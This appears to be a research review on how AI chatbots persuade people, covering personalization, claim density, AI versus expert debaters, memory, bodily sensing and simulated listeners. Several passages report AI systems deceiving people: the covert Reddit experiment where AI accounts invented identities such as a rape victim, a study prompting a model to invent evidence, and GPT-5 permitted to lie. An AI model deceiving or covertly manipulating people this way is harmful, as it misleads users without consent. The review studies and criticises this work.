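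According to Yazan and colleagues, every chatbot in three of these experiments used political preferences that participants had given in advance. When the researchers later analyzed which strategies accompanied the largest shifts, personalization ranked first. A fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalize its answers, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the personalized group.

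The fourth experiment provides better evidence because it assigned personalization at random. A referee noted in the published reviews of the manuscript, then called *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that the evidence linking personalized replies to persuasion was only correlational. Participants who are open to persuasion may say more about themselves, which gives the AI more to personalize, so personalization and persuasion would rise together even if neither caused the other. As in the British studies, the chatbot in the comparison group could still learn about voters from their replies.

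Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments on immigration and school policy to compare two theories of persuasion. According to the first, customization makes a message more persuasive by fitting it to the recipient's traits and beliefs. According to the second, elaboration matters more: people change their minds when a conversation makes them think an argument through. These theories are hard to test with human persuaders, whose tone or facial expressions can vary between conversations. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) explains that a language model can keep its tone and style consistent over thousands of conversations.

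Neither microtargeting nor conversation clearly beat a generic message, so neither theory was well supported. The microtargeting result is compatible with the British studies, since this experiment was too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points. The conversation result conflicts with them, perhaps because conversations persuade more only when they contain more information than the static message. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by counting the claims in both sets of experiments.

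### The number of facts

If personal information adds so little, something else must explain why these conversations persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the main cause is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to find 466,769 such claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers ($r=0.87$).

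Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38), so the effect of prior information was roughly as large as the increase associated with one or two extra claims. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among developer models. The most persuasive strategy was instructing the AI to lead with new facts, studies and expert opinions.

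However, the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not numbers of claims, and a strategy that adds facts also changes what the AI argues about and how. Across strategies, the correlation between number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

The supplementary results also contain an exception. The table shows four of the strategies in Study 3:

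| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Basic instruction | 4.3 | 0 |

In the social norms strategy, the AI was instructed to show that other people supported the proposal. This produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction but persuaded people less. The debate strategy produced only slightly more claims than social norms but did about 2 points better. So the content of the claims matters, and a reason to support a policy may persuade people more than hearing that others already support it.

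Accuracy mattered less. In Study 2, the researchers told one model to invent evidence whenever this would be more persuasive. The model made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive (−0.73 points, $P=0.157$). So inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making many claims, not the reason they worked. This side effect was large in some models. For example, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information strategy, compared with 78% under the others.

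The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if it combined the best model, strategy, training and personalization. In the 500 conversations that they predicted would be the most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in these conversations, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in an average conversation.

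### Expert humans and an AI at human speed

An AI can write several hundred words in the time a person needs to type a sentence. If facts are what persuade people, this speed should give it an advantage over even the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg and a partly different team released in June 2026, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The article's description of the method does not suggest that the AI received personal information in advance. The AI's prompt used the information strategy from the earlier studies, and both the AI and the human persuaders could respond to what people wrote.

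The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They shifted people's attitudes to ten British policies by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament. Their lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of conversations in their careers, and 4.6 points over 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

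In a further study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A tool showed them the AI's instructions, how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. After coaching, they used about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly (+1.0 points, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

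The same study included an AI that had to write messages about as short as the coached debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. These limits removed the AI's advantage, and the estimated difference in persuasion between it and the debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay per message | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the unconstrained AI (points) |
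|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | About 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 4.6 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | 0 |

The last column compares each group with the AI conversations in its own study, so the debaters trail the AI by 6.0 points here but by 4.6 in the combined analysis. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.

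This is the best evidence so far that the number of claims matters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Limiting the AI also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were by about 12 points each, and of how well it understood them by 6.8 points.

But the AI at human speed made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded people no better, which suggests that the number of claims isn't all that matters. The debaters may have chosen their facts more carefully, fitted them better to what the other person had said, or relied on good arguments that contain nothing to fact-check. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims and included the limited AI, the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, though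 this could be chance (−0.1 to 3.0).

Besides reducing the number of facts, the limit on the AI left it less room to respond to people's reasons. In 294 words, a model can answer several objections and add new evidence, but in 55 it has to choose among these. Less complete answers may therefore explain some of the lost persuasion, which is consistent with the drop in how well people felt understood.

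Facts may also matter less when the goal is to get people to act. In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet people rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, with the largest gap in helping them plan how to act. Earlier research by some of the same team found that conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action.

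When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's advantage on donations had also disappeared.

### Quantity as a substitute for knowing the listener

The effects of information density and tailoring may overlap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or an AI that makes many claims might be more likely to include one that matters to a particular person.

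In that case, an AI could cover most of a person's likely reasons without needing to know which ones they hold. Suppose 5% of the claims it might make would address what matters to a given listener. If it picks $n$ of them at random, the chance that at least one addresses what matters is $1-0.95^n$, which is 14% for 3 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. Knowing the listener's reasons would therefore help a persuader that can make only three claims far more than one that can make 37.

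This could explain why prior information added so little in long conversations. If so, a larger benefit would be most likely to appear with short messages. In the debates with human opponents, GPT-4's messages were only one or two sentences long, but it knew people's traits, not their reasons. A better test would compare two AIs limited to about 50 words per message, one given people's reasons in advance and one that has to discover them.

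## Personal information that the AI infers, remembers or senses

In the British political studies, participants typed their opinions and reasons into a questionnaire, and the researchers passed these answers to the AI. A chatbot in everyday use can get personal information without a questionnaire, by guessing it from what someone has posted online, keeping notes on earlier chats or reading a sensor.

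There is little evidence so far that personal information an AI infers, remembers or senses makes it more persuasive. Guessed traits made almost no difference on Reddit, and giving a chatbot a memory did not make people more willing to follow its advice. Hidden heart-rate data seemed to help, but only 24 people took part in that study. Some of these experiments also measured trust and perceived persuasiveness, which often did not change along with people's opinions and decisions.

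### Guessing traits from Reddit posts

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post and explain an opinion, and others try to change their mind. A poster who reconsiders awards the commenter a "delta" (∆).

The team's anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI received only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, another language model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The AI then received these guesses along with the post. In the third condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments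 that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guessed traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
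| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The guessed traits added 1.2 percentage points. The 478 posts in the analysis work out at about 159 per condition, which fits the published intervals. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$1.2\pm 1.96\times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.180\times 0.820}{159}+\frac{0.168\times 0.832}{159}}\approx 1.2\pm 8.3,$$

or roughly −7 to +10 points. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit.

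The generic AI also had the post, in which people normally give their reasons, so it could already answer their arguments. As in the debates with GPT-4, the comparison shows only what information about traits adds when the AI can already do this.

The AI's lead over human users is much larger, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and dropped more than half from the analysis because the posts were later deleted. They don't say in their summary whether they treated the human comments the same way. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. That is still nearly three times the human rate, but about half the average of the three AI conditions.

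The AI also invented life stories. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026, *How Far Did They Go?*) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. These inventions may explain part of the AI's lead, because a person who sticks to the truth can't choose the most useful biography for each argument. The released comments aren't labeled by condition, so outsiders can't check whether the AI invented more about itself when it had the poster's traits.

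We can learn little about dialogue from these results. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 could have been follow-ups. If a poster objected, the AI almost never replied. In effect, the researchers tested static messages with a median length of 226 words. Posters on this forum have also asked others to challenge their views, and a delta doesn't measure how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

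### Consent and the reaction

The people who read the comments had not agreed to take part in a study and did not know that an AI was writing to them. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the forum in April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

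The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible to carry out, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, and that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that research participants are providing a service and must hear about the risks, even low ones.

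The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. Swissinfo reported concern that profiling Reddit users by guessing their traits might have broken data protection law.

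### What a wrong guess costs

It is unclear how often the guesses about Reddit users were right. The researchers had no survey answers to compare them with and reported no other check. The other experiments in this section don't show how accurately current models infer traits from text either. In *Tailored to you*, the researchers told the model to use what people had stated and not to speculate further. *Tailored to you* calls the effects of inferred traits an important gap.

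The accuracy matters because a wrong guess can do harm. Let $a$ be the chance that a guess is right, $b$ the gain over a generic message when it is right, and $c$ the loss when it is wrong. The average benefit of using the guess is

$$ab-(1-a)c,$$

which is positive only if $a>c/(b+c)$. In Hackenburg and Margetts' test of static political messages, incorrectly targeted messages moved people about 3.1 points less than generic ones. If a correct guess gained 1 point, the model would have to be right more than 3.1/4.1 ≈ 76% of the time to come out ahead. In fact their correctly targeted messages also did slightly worse than the generic ones, in which case even perfect guesses would not have helped.

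The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of traits a model guesses. If a model guesses five traits, each with an 80% chance of being right, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for only $0.8^5\approx 33\%$ of people. A persuader could reduce this risk by using only the guesses it is most confident about.

The harm from a wrong guess in a conversation probably depends on whether the AI mentions it. Suppose a model wrongly concludes from the shop owner's posts about school holidays that she has children, and argues for the sugar tax by talking about children's teeth. If it says "as a mother", she can correct it, though she may resent the assumption. If it has instructions never to mention what it knows, as GPT-4 did in the debates, she sees only an argument that doesn't concern her, so she has no reason to correct the model and it may repeat the mistake.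 *Tailored to you* also cites earlier work in which models' inferences about users led to stereotyping.

The difference in the Reddit experiment may have been only 1.2 points because trait matching was of little use, or because it helped when the guess was right and hurt when it was wrong.

### Remembering earlier conversations

A chatbot that remembers what someone told it yesterday has less need to guess. In *Tailored to you*, a study from Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

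- The memory version received a summary of all the person's previous sessions.
- The survey version received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances.
- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.

The study did not measure whether people changed their opinion on an issue. The closest outcome it measured was advice uptake, meaning how willing people said they were to accept the model's suggestions and act on them. After the first session, uptake was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the memory version than with the control version, and 0.41 lower with the survey version. But the memory version had no stored information to use on the first day, so it differed from the control version only in its instructions, which explained how to personalize replies. Those instructions can apparently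 make people less willing to take advice even when the model has no personal information about them.

Uptake rose in all three groups over the following days. It rose faster with the survey version than with the control version, which narrowed the gap. The rise with the memory version was not clearly faster than with the control version. The researchers suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them before they have got used to it, but this wouldn't explain the low uptake on the memory version's first day.

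Personalization didn't make people like the model more, though they rated both personalized versions as much more tailored to them. As the days passed, they felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful, but equally so with the control version. In an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which *Tailored to you* summarizes, access to past chats also didn't make an AI more likeable, although people came to see it more as a friend than a tool.

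Memory might still affect persuasion indirectly, by getting people to say more about themselves. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster over the five days with the memory version. The average was 3.34 details with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance ($P=0.052$). People did not rate the conversations with memory as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. An AI could later use such details to address someone's actual reasons, but the study did not test this.

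After the last session, the researchers gave people a different task, in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household item. People who had talked to the version with memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. The result was exploratory ($P=0.027$), so it needs to be replicated. If it replicates, it suggests that memory makes people somewhat more receptive to an AI's ideas without making them uncritical.

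### Personal facts, personality and warmth

A chatbot that has built a profile of a user can use it to choose its arguments, examples or tone. Two experiments varied these separately, using information from questionnaires. Commercial chatbots now store the same kind of information. For instance, ChatGPT has offered to save users' "financial memories" since June 2026.

In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the AI had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it in every condition. The researchers then added profile-matched arguments, style matching, both or neither. To match arguments to the profile, the AI connected each reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their job, income or household. To match style, it adapted its reply length, punctuation, tone and caution to the participant's personality. With a very extraverted person, for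 example, it was supposed to sound energetic and use exclamation marks or emojis.

Style matching had no reliable effect. The share of people who changed their ranking was 53.3% with style matching and 40.8% without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. On average, people moved about as far toward the AI's ranking with style matching (1.22) as without it (1.25).

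The profile-matched arguments made more people change their ranking and increased the average movement toward the AI's ranking from 0.98 to 1.48. On this measure, swapping two neighboring stocks to match the AI's order counts as 2, so the gain amounts to about one extra swap for every four people. Not all of the extra change was toward the AI's ranking, because the total amount of change rose by 0.70 while movement toward the AI's ranking rose by only 0.50.

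Participants had also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each stock. The gap between the AI's top and last choices shifted in the AI's favor by 27.6 points with profile-matched arguments and 27.4 points without them. Matching the arguments to people's profiles therefore changed how they ranked the stocks but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest. A small effect is still possible, because the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 10 points in either direction.

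Yazan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, an effect on ratings but not on decisions. In the contextualized condition of their flood-barrier experiment, the assistant said it would explain the budget "based on your background", then drew analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In the warm condition, it praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The comparison group got a plain version that did neither.

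The main measure of persuasion was how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Contextualization alone made the assistant about 7.1 points less persuasive than the plain version, and warmth alone made it about 7.2 points less persuasive. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance ($P=0.285$).

Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer than the others, and the extra words weren't about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate negative effects of contextualization and warmth were no longer significant. But length doesn't explain why contextualization did no harm when the assistant was warm, since it added the same number of words in that case. The researchers suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant but seem out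 of place coming from a neutral one.

None of this clearly affected what participants decided. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. A change of a few points in confidence may not be enough to change a yes-or-no decision, and this decision had no consequences for the participants.

### Heart rate and pupil size

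Unlike a profile, which stays the same during a conversation, heart rate and pupil size can change after every message. These signals might show that an argument has affected the person, but not what the person thinks of it.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen from a list. In half the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the measurements. In the other half, it had neither the measurements nor these instructions.

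In the first two conversations, one with sensing and one without, participants did not know about the sensing. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

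On a 0 to 100 scale, that extra shift would be about 9.5 points, far more than the 0.43 points from opinions and reasons in the British political studies. But the interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

It is also unclear whether the signals were responsible, because the model's instructions were different in the sensing conversations too. In an earlier test by Wei and colleagues, judges who compared the model's replies saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both signals and instructions, 15.1% when it had only instructions and 2.8% when it had only signals. The model clearly wrote differently when it had both, but this doesn't show that it read people's emotions correctly.

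The difference in writing might be enough to explain the result. With sensing, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without. People may have been more persuaded because the chatbot made more statements and asked questions less often. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same instructions but another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the signals themselves would not matter.

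### When opinions and impressions diverge

The table separates what people thought or did from what they said about the AI. Each row compares a version of the AI that had a particular personalization feature with one that didn't.

| Feature | Opinion or decision | Trust or liking | Perceived persuasiveness or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (*Tailored to you*) | Less willing to follow advice at first | No clear change | Not measured |
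| Profile-matched arguments (Rahman and colleagues) | Rankings moved more, investment ratings did not | No clear change | Higher |
| Matched style (Rahman and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Contextualization in a neutral tone (Yazan and colleagues) | Confidence in experts fell less, decisions did not clearly change | No clear change | Not measured |
| Hidden bodily signals (Wei and colleagues) | Moved more | Not reported | Higher |

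No feature in the table clearly changed trust or liking, including those that changed opinions or decisions. So a company that tracked only users' trust in its chatbot could miss a change in how strongly the chatbot influences them. People reported feeling more influenced when the arguments were matched to their profiles (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), but they still moved toward the AI's ranking.

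People can move toward advice even when they rate it poorly. In the stock experiment, people whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most toward it, but were also less likely to consider the AI's ranking right. They moved more partly because they had more room to move. As a share of that room, they moved about as much as other people did, so their lower opinion of the advice did not make them resist it more.

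Trust also has more than one component. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who thought the assistant was competent were persuaded more, while those who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it were persuaded less. These are only correlations, and the researchers measured trust after the conversation, when people already knew whether they had changed their minds.

People's ratings of how persuasive a chatbot is can change without a matching change in their opinions. Halfway through the headset study, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read their bodily signals. Ratings of its persuasiveness then dropped sharply, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but people moved toward the chatbot's side about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the same point, so it may not have caused the drop in ratings. One participant, by contrast,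 reported finding the chatbot's points valid but keeping a strongly held opinion.

In some of the older evidence for trait matching, Simchon and colleagues found that readers rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, but did not measure whether the ads changed readers' opinions.

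## Following persuasion turn by turn with real and simulated listeners

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions only before and after the conversation, so they don't show which reply changed someone's mind. A person whose rating falls from 70 to 60 may have shifted a little after every message, or may have dropped to 45 after the second and then partly recovered. To track these changes, researchers have asked people for a rating after every message and trained classifiers to find signs of persuasion in the text. They have also replaced the person with a simulated listener, a language model that plays someone being persuaded.

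Personal information has helped AI persuaders more with simulated listeners than with real people. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders scored 18% higher when they could read the simulated listener's profile. In the British political studies, giving the AI personal information in advance added 0.43 points, or about 5%. The simulated gain is probably inflated because the profile the persuader reads also serves as the listener's instructions for how to behave.

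### Asking people after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 talked with Americans and argued against whatever position they leaned toward. It wrote at most 300 characters per message, and its instructions allowed it to lie. In the standard format, it sent four messages, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each one.

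The most detailed data come from 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". A clustering algorithm sorted their ratings into two groups. The 44 people in one group had moved about 4 points toward GPT-5's side by the end, and the 40 in the other had moved about 44. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group. However, the researchers had set the algorithm to find two groups, so it would have done so even if the responses had varied smoothly. The second group's change over time is more informative. Its members moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back, which a before-and-after measurement would have missed.

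Asking people for a rating after every message may affect their answers, for instance by making them want to look consistent. Jiang and colleagues found that people changed their position less often as a conversation went on, and rarely after about 20 turns.

Ratings at every turn can also link a change of mind to a particular event. In two conditions of *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second AI joined as a fellow listener and gave in to the persuader. Participants' acceptance jumped between the second and third turns, while in the control condition it rose more gradually. The researchers attribute the jump to the second AI's example.

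The belief-tracing study also has a "personalized" condition, but there the word means that its 106 participants chose a decision from their own lives to discuss, such as whether to leave a stressful job. GPT-5 did not receive a profile of them, so the condition doesn't measure the value of prior information.

### Belief as a network of related claims

The same researchers built a simulated listener that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements that each have a probability, with links that specify how the truth of one affects the probability of another. The network for the social media claim includes the statements that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans and that digital literacy programs reduce the harm. The researchers made networks for 27 of the topics from the GPT-4 debates, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each. These networks represent what language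 models expect people to believe, because one model proposed the statements and links, and another estimated the probabilities by filling in a survey as a random American adult.

Each message from the persuader changes the network in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five arguments. For each one, it notes which belief the argument concerns, whether it helps the persuader, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
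2. A formula updates the probabilities.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

The formula uses three numbers for each argument. The first, $\phi$, is the argument's rhetorical force for this listener, who may respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority. The second, $r$, is its relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1. The third, $p$, is its direction, where 1 fully supports the persuader's side, 0 fully opposes it and 0.5 is neutral. They combine into a likelihood ratio:

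$$f=\frac{\phi}{3}\,r,\qquad u=2(p-0.5),\qquad LR=\begin{cases}1+fu & \text{if } u>0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+f|u|} & \text{if } u<0\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } u=0\end{cases}$$

If a belief favors the persuader's side, the simulator multiplies the belief's odds by $LR$, and the change spreads through the links to the main claim.

Here is one update with invented numbers. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that feeds shorten attention spans. If they do, the listener considers it 66% likely that social media are making people stupid, and if they don't, 34%. Belief in the main claim therefore starts at 50%. The persuader now argues that feeds shorten attention spans, with $\phi=0.9$, $r=1$ and $p=0.9$. This gives $f=0.3$, $u=0.8$ and $LR=1.24$. The odds of the attention-span belief rise from 1 to 1.24, which is a probability of $1.24/2.24\approx 55.4\%$. Belief in the main claim becomes

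$$0.554\times 0.66+0.446\times 0.34\approx 51.7\%.$$

If the listener had already been 90% sure about attention spans, the same message would have added about 0.6 points instead of 1.7. In this model, a persuader does better by finding the premise the listener is unsure about, which is a form of argument-level tailoring. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about people. The formula also has no term for having heard an argument before, so repeating it can raise the odds again.

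### How well the network predicts people

The researchers compared the network with two ordinary simulated listeners. One was a language model instructed to play the participant, and the other also had the network's structure in its prompt.

| Listener | Human-likeness (0–100) | Prediction error (points) | Extra movement from bare assertion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 |
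| Language model with the network in its prompt | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 |
| Language model alone | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 | Not measured |

The human-likeness scores look impressive, but they come from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read the conversations and ratings.

Prediction error is a more direct test. The researchers started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of a person who had started out similarly. The belief network did best, but only by about a quarter of a point, on a single topic. All three simulators had smaller errors than the real people used as a benchmark. But two people who start with the same beliefs can end up far apart, so a simulator could beat a real person on this measure by always giving a typical answer, without imitating people perfectly.

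The last column shows the belief network's clearest advantage. The researchers tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated at every turn that the proposition was true, or false. The ordinary simulated listeners moved more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the listener by 0.3 points and repetition moved it by 89. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked first with one ordinary listener and second with the other, ahead of most of the leading commercial models, but last with the belief network. A persuader trained against the ordinary listeners might therefore learn just to repeat itself.

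### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Another method looks for persuasion in transcripts without asking anyone for a rating. As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. With activations $h$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, a probe with two possible answers computes

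$$P(\text{persuaded})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe of this kind on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, using only about 100 invented conversations for each outcome. They then applied it after each turn of other conversations, giving it everything said up to that point. This takes much less computation than asking a language model for a judgment after each turn, because the model already produces the activations as it reads the text.

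Conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity averaged 20 turns. The probe best predicted the outcome around turns 8 to 12, when people typically said they would donate. Conversations in which GPT models wrote both sides averaged 10 turns, and the signal appeared only in the last one or two. The simulated listeners typically stayed skeptical until the end and then gave in.

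The probe detects words that sound like agreement, which people may say some time after they change their minds, or without changing them at all. In one failed attempt, its estimate fell sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" Because most of the original conversations ended in success, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 write extra failures for the test data, so the "human" results are partly synthetic. They also trained probes to detect the listener's personality. Neither these probes nor the language models they tested were consistently best at it, probably because a short conversation reveals little about someone's personality.

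### Persuading a client with a profile

Ψ-Bench tests how well language models persuade simulated people, whom Han and colleagues call clients. It includes 500 debates based on Reddit posts, 90 counseling conversations and 100 everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays every client using a profile that includes personality and speaking style. The same model scores each conversation on nine-point scales, including how well the persuader adapted to the client ("Personalize") and how much it influenced the client ("Effect").

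Ten models acted as persuaders in three-round conversations, at first without seeing the profile. Most argued well but were only moderately persuasive. Even the best, GPT-5.1, averaged 5.79 for Effect.

The researchers also ran six-round debates with five of the models and scored them after each round. Personalize scores leveled off before Effect scores, so the later rounds made the AI more persuasive without making it much better adapted to the client. The stronger models kept improving, probably because they kept finding new arguments. Smaller models sometimes repeated themselves, which lowered their Personalize scores but not always their Effect scores. This is another sign that repetition may sway simulated listeners too easily.

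When the persuader could see the full profile and had instructions to plan around it, all ten models improved. On average, Personalize rose by 41% and Effect by 18%, which is about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale. Some of this gain may come from the planning or the longer prompt. To check, the researchers gave two of the models the profile least like the client's. The table shows the Effect scores for one of them, DeepSeek-v3.2:

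| Scenario | No profile | Wrong profile | Correct profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4.81 | 5.17 | 5.87 |
| Counseling | 5.25 | 5.44 | 5.50 |
| Everyday request | 3.34 | 3.08 | 4.53 |

Han and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong profile has little effect is true only on average. In debates, the wrong profile produced about a third of the gain from the correct one, and in counseling about three quarters. With everyday requests it lowered scores, especially for the other model, Qwen3-8B, which fell from 4.12 to 3.02. Correct information does seem to help these persuaders, but the comparison with no profile overstates how much it helps in debates and counseling.

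The persuader also did well when it used a small model trained to guess the profile from what the client had said during the conversation. With these guesses, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 5.70 in debates, close to its 5.87 with the real profile. Yet the guesses were only slightly more similar to the real profiles than the deliberately wrong ones were (52.4 against 47.3 out of 100). A few relevant facts may be enough, and a persuader can often learn those during the conversation. This might also explain why prior information helped little with real people.

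### Listeners with experiences behind their opinions

A profile can list what someone believes and wants without explaining why. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of two people who find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person but wouldn't address the second person's reason. A message matched to their shared belief and wish would miss this difference.

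The benchmark therefore has 1,000 simulated people, five for each of 200 topics, whose backgrounds link their opinions to experiences, trusted sources and possible reasons to reconsider. One, Fiona, has learned from her walking group that actual receipts differ from estimates based on what each member might pay. When the persuader tells her how much the British government spends on supporting asylum seekers, she asks whether the total comes directly from the accounts or from scaling up a per-taxpayer figure. She raised this doubt in all three runs of the conversation, but without the background her objection changed from run to run.

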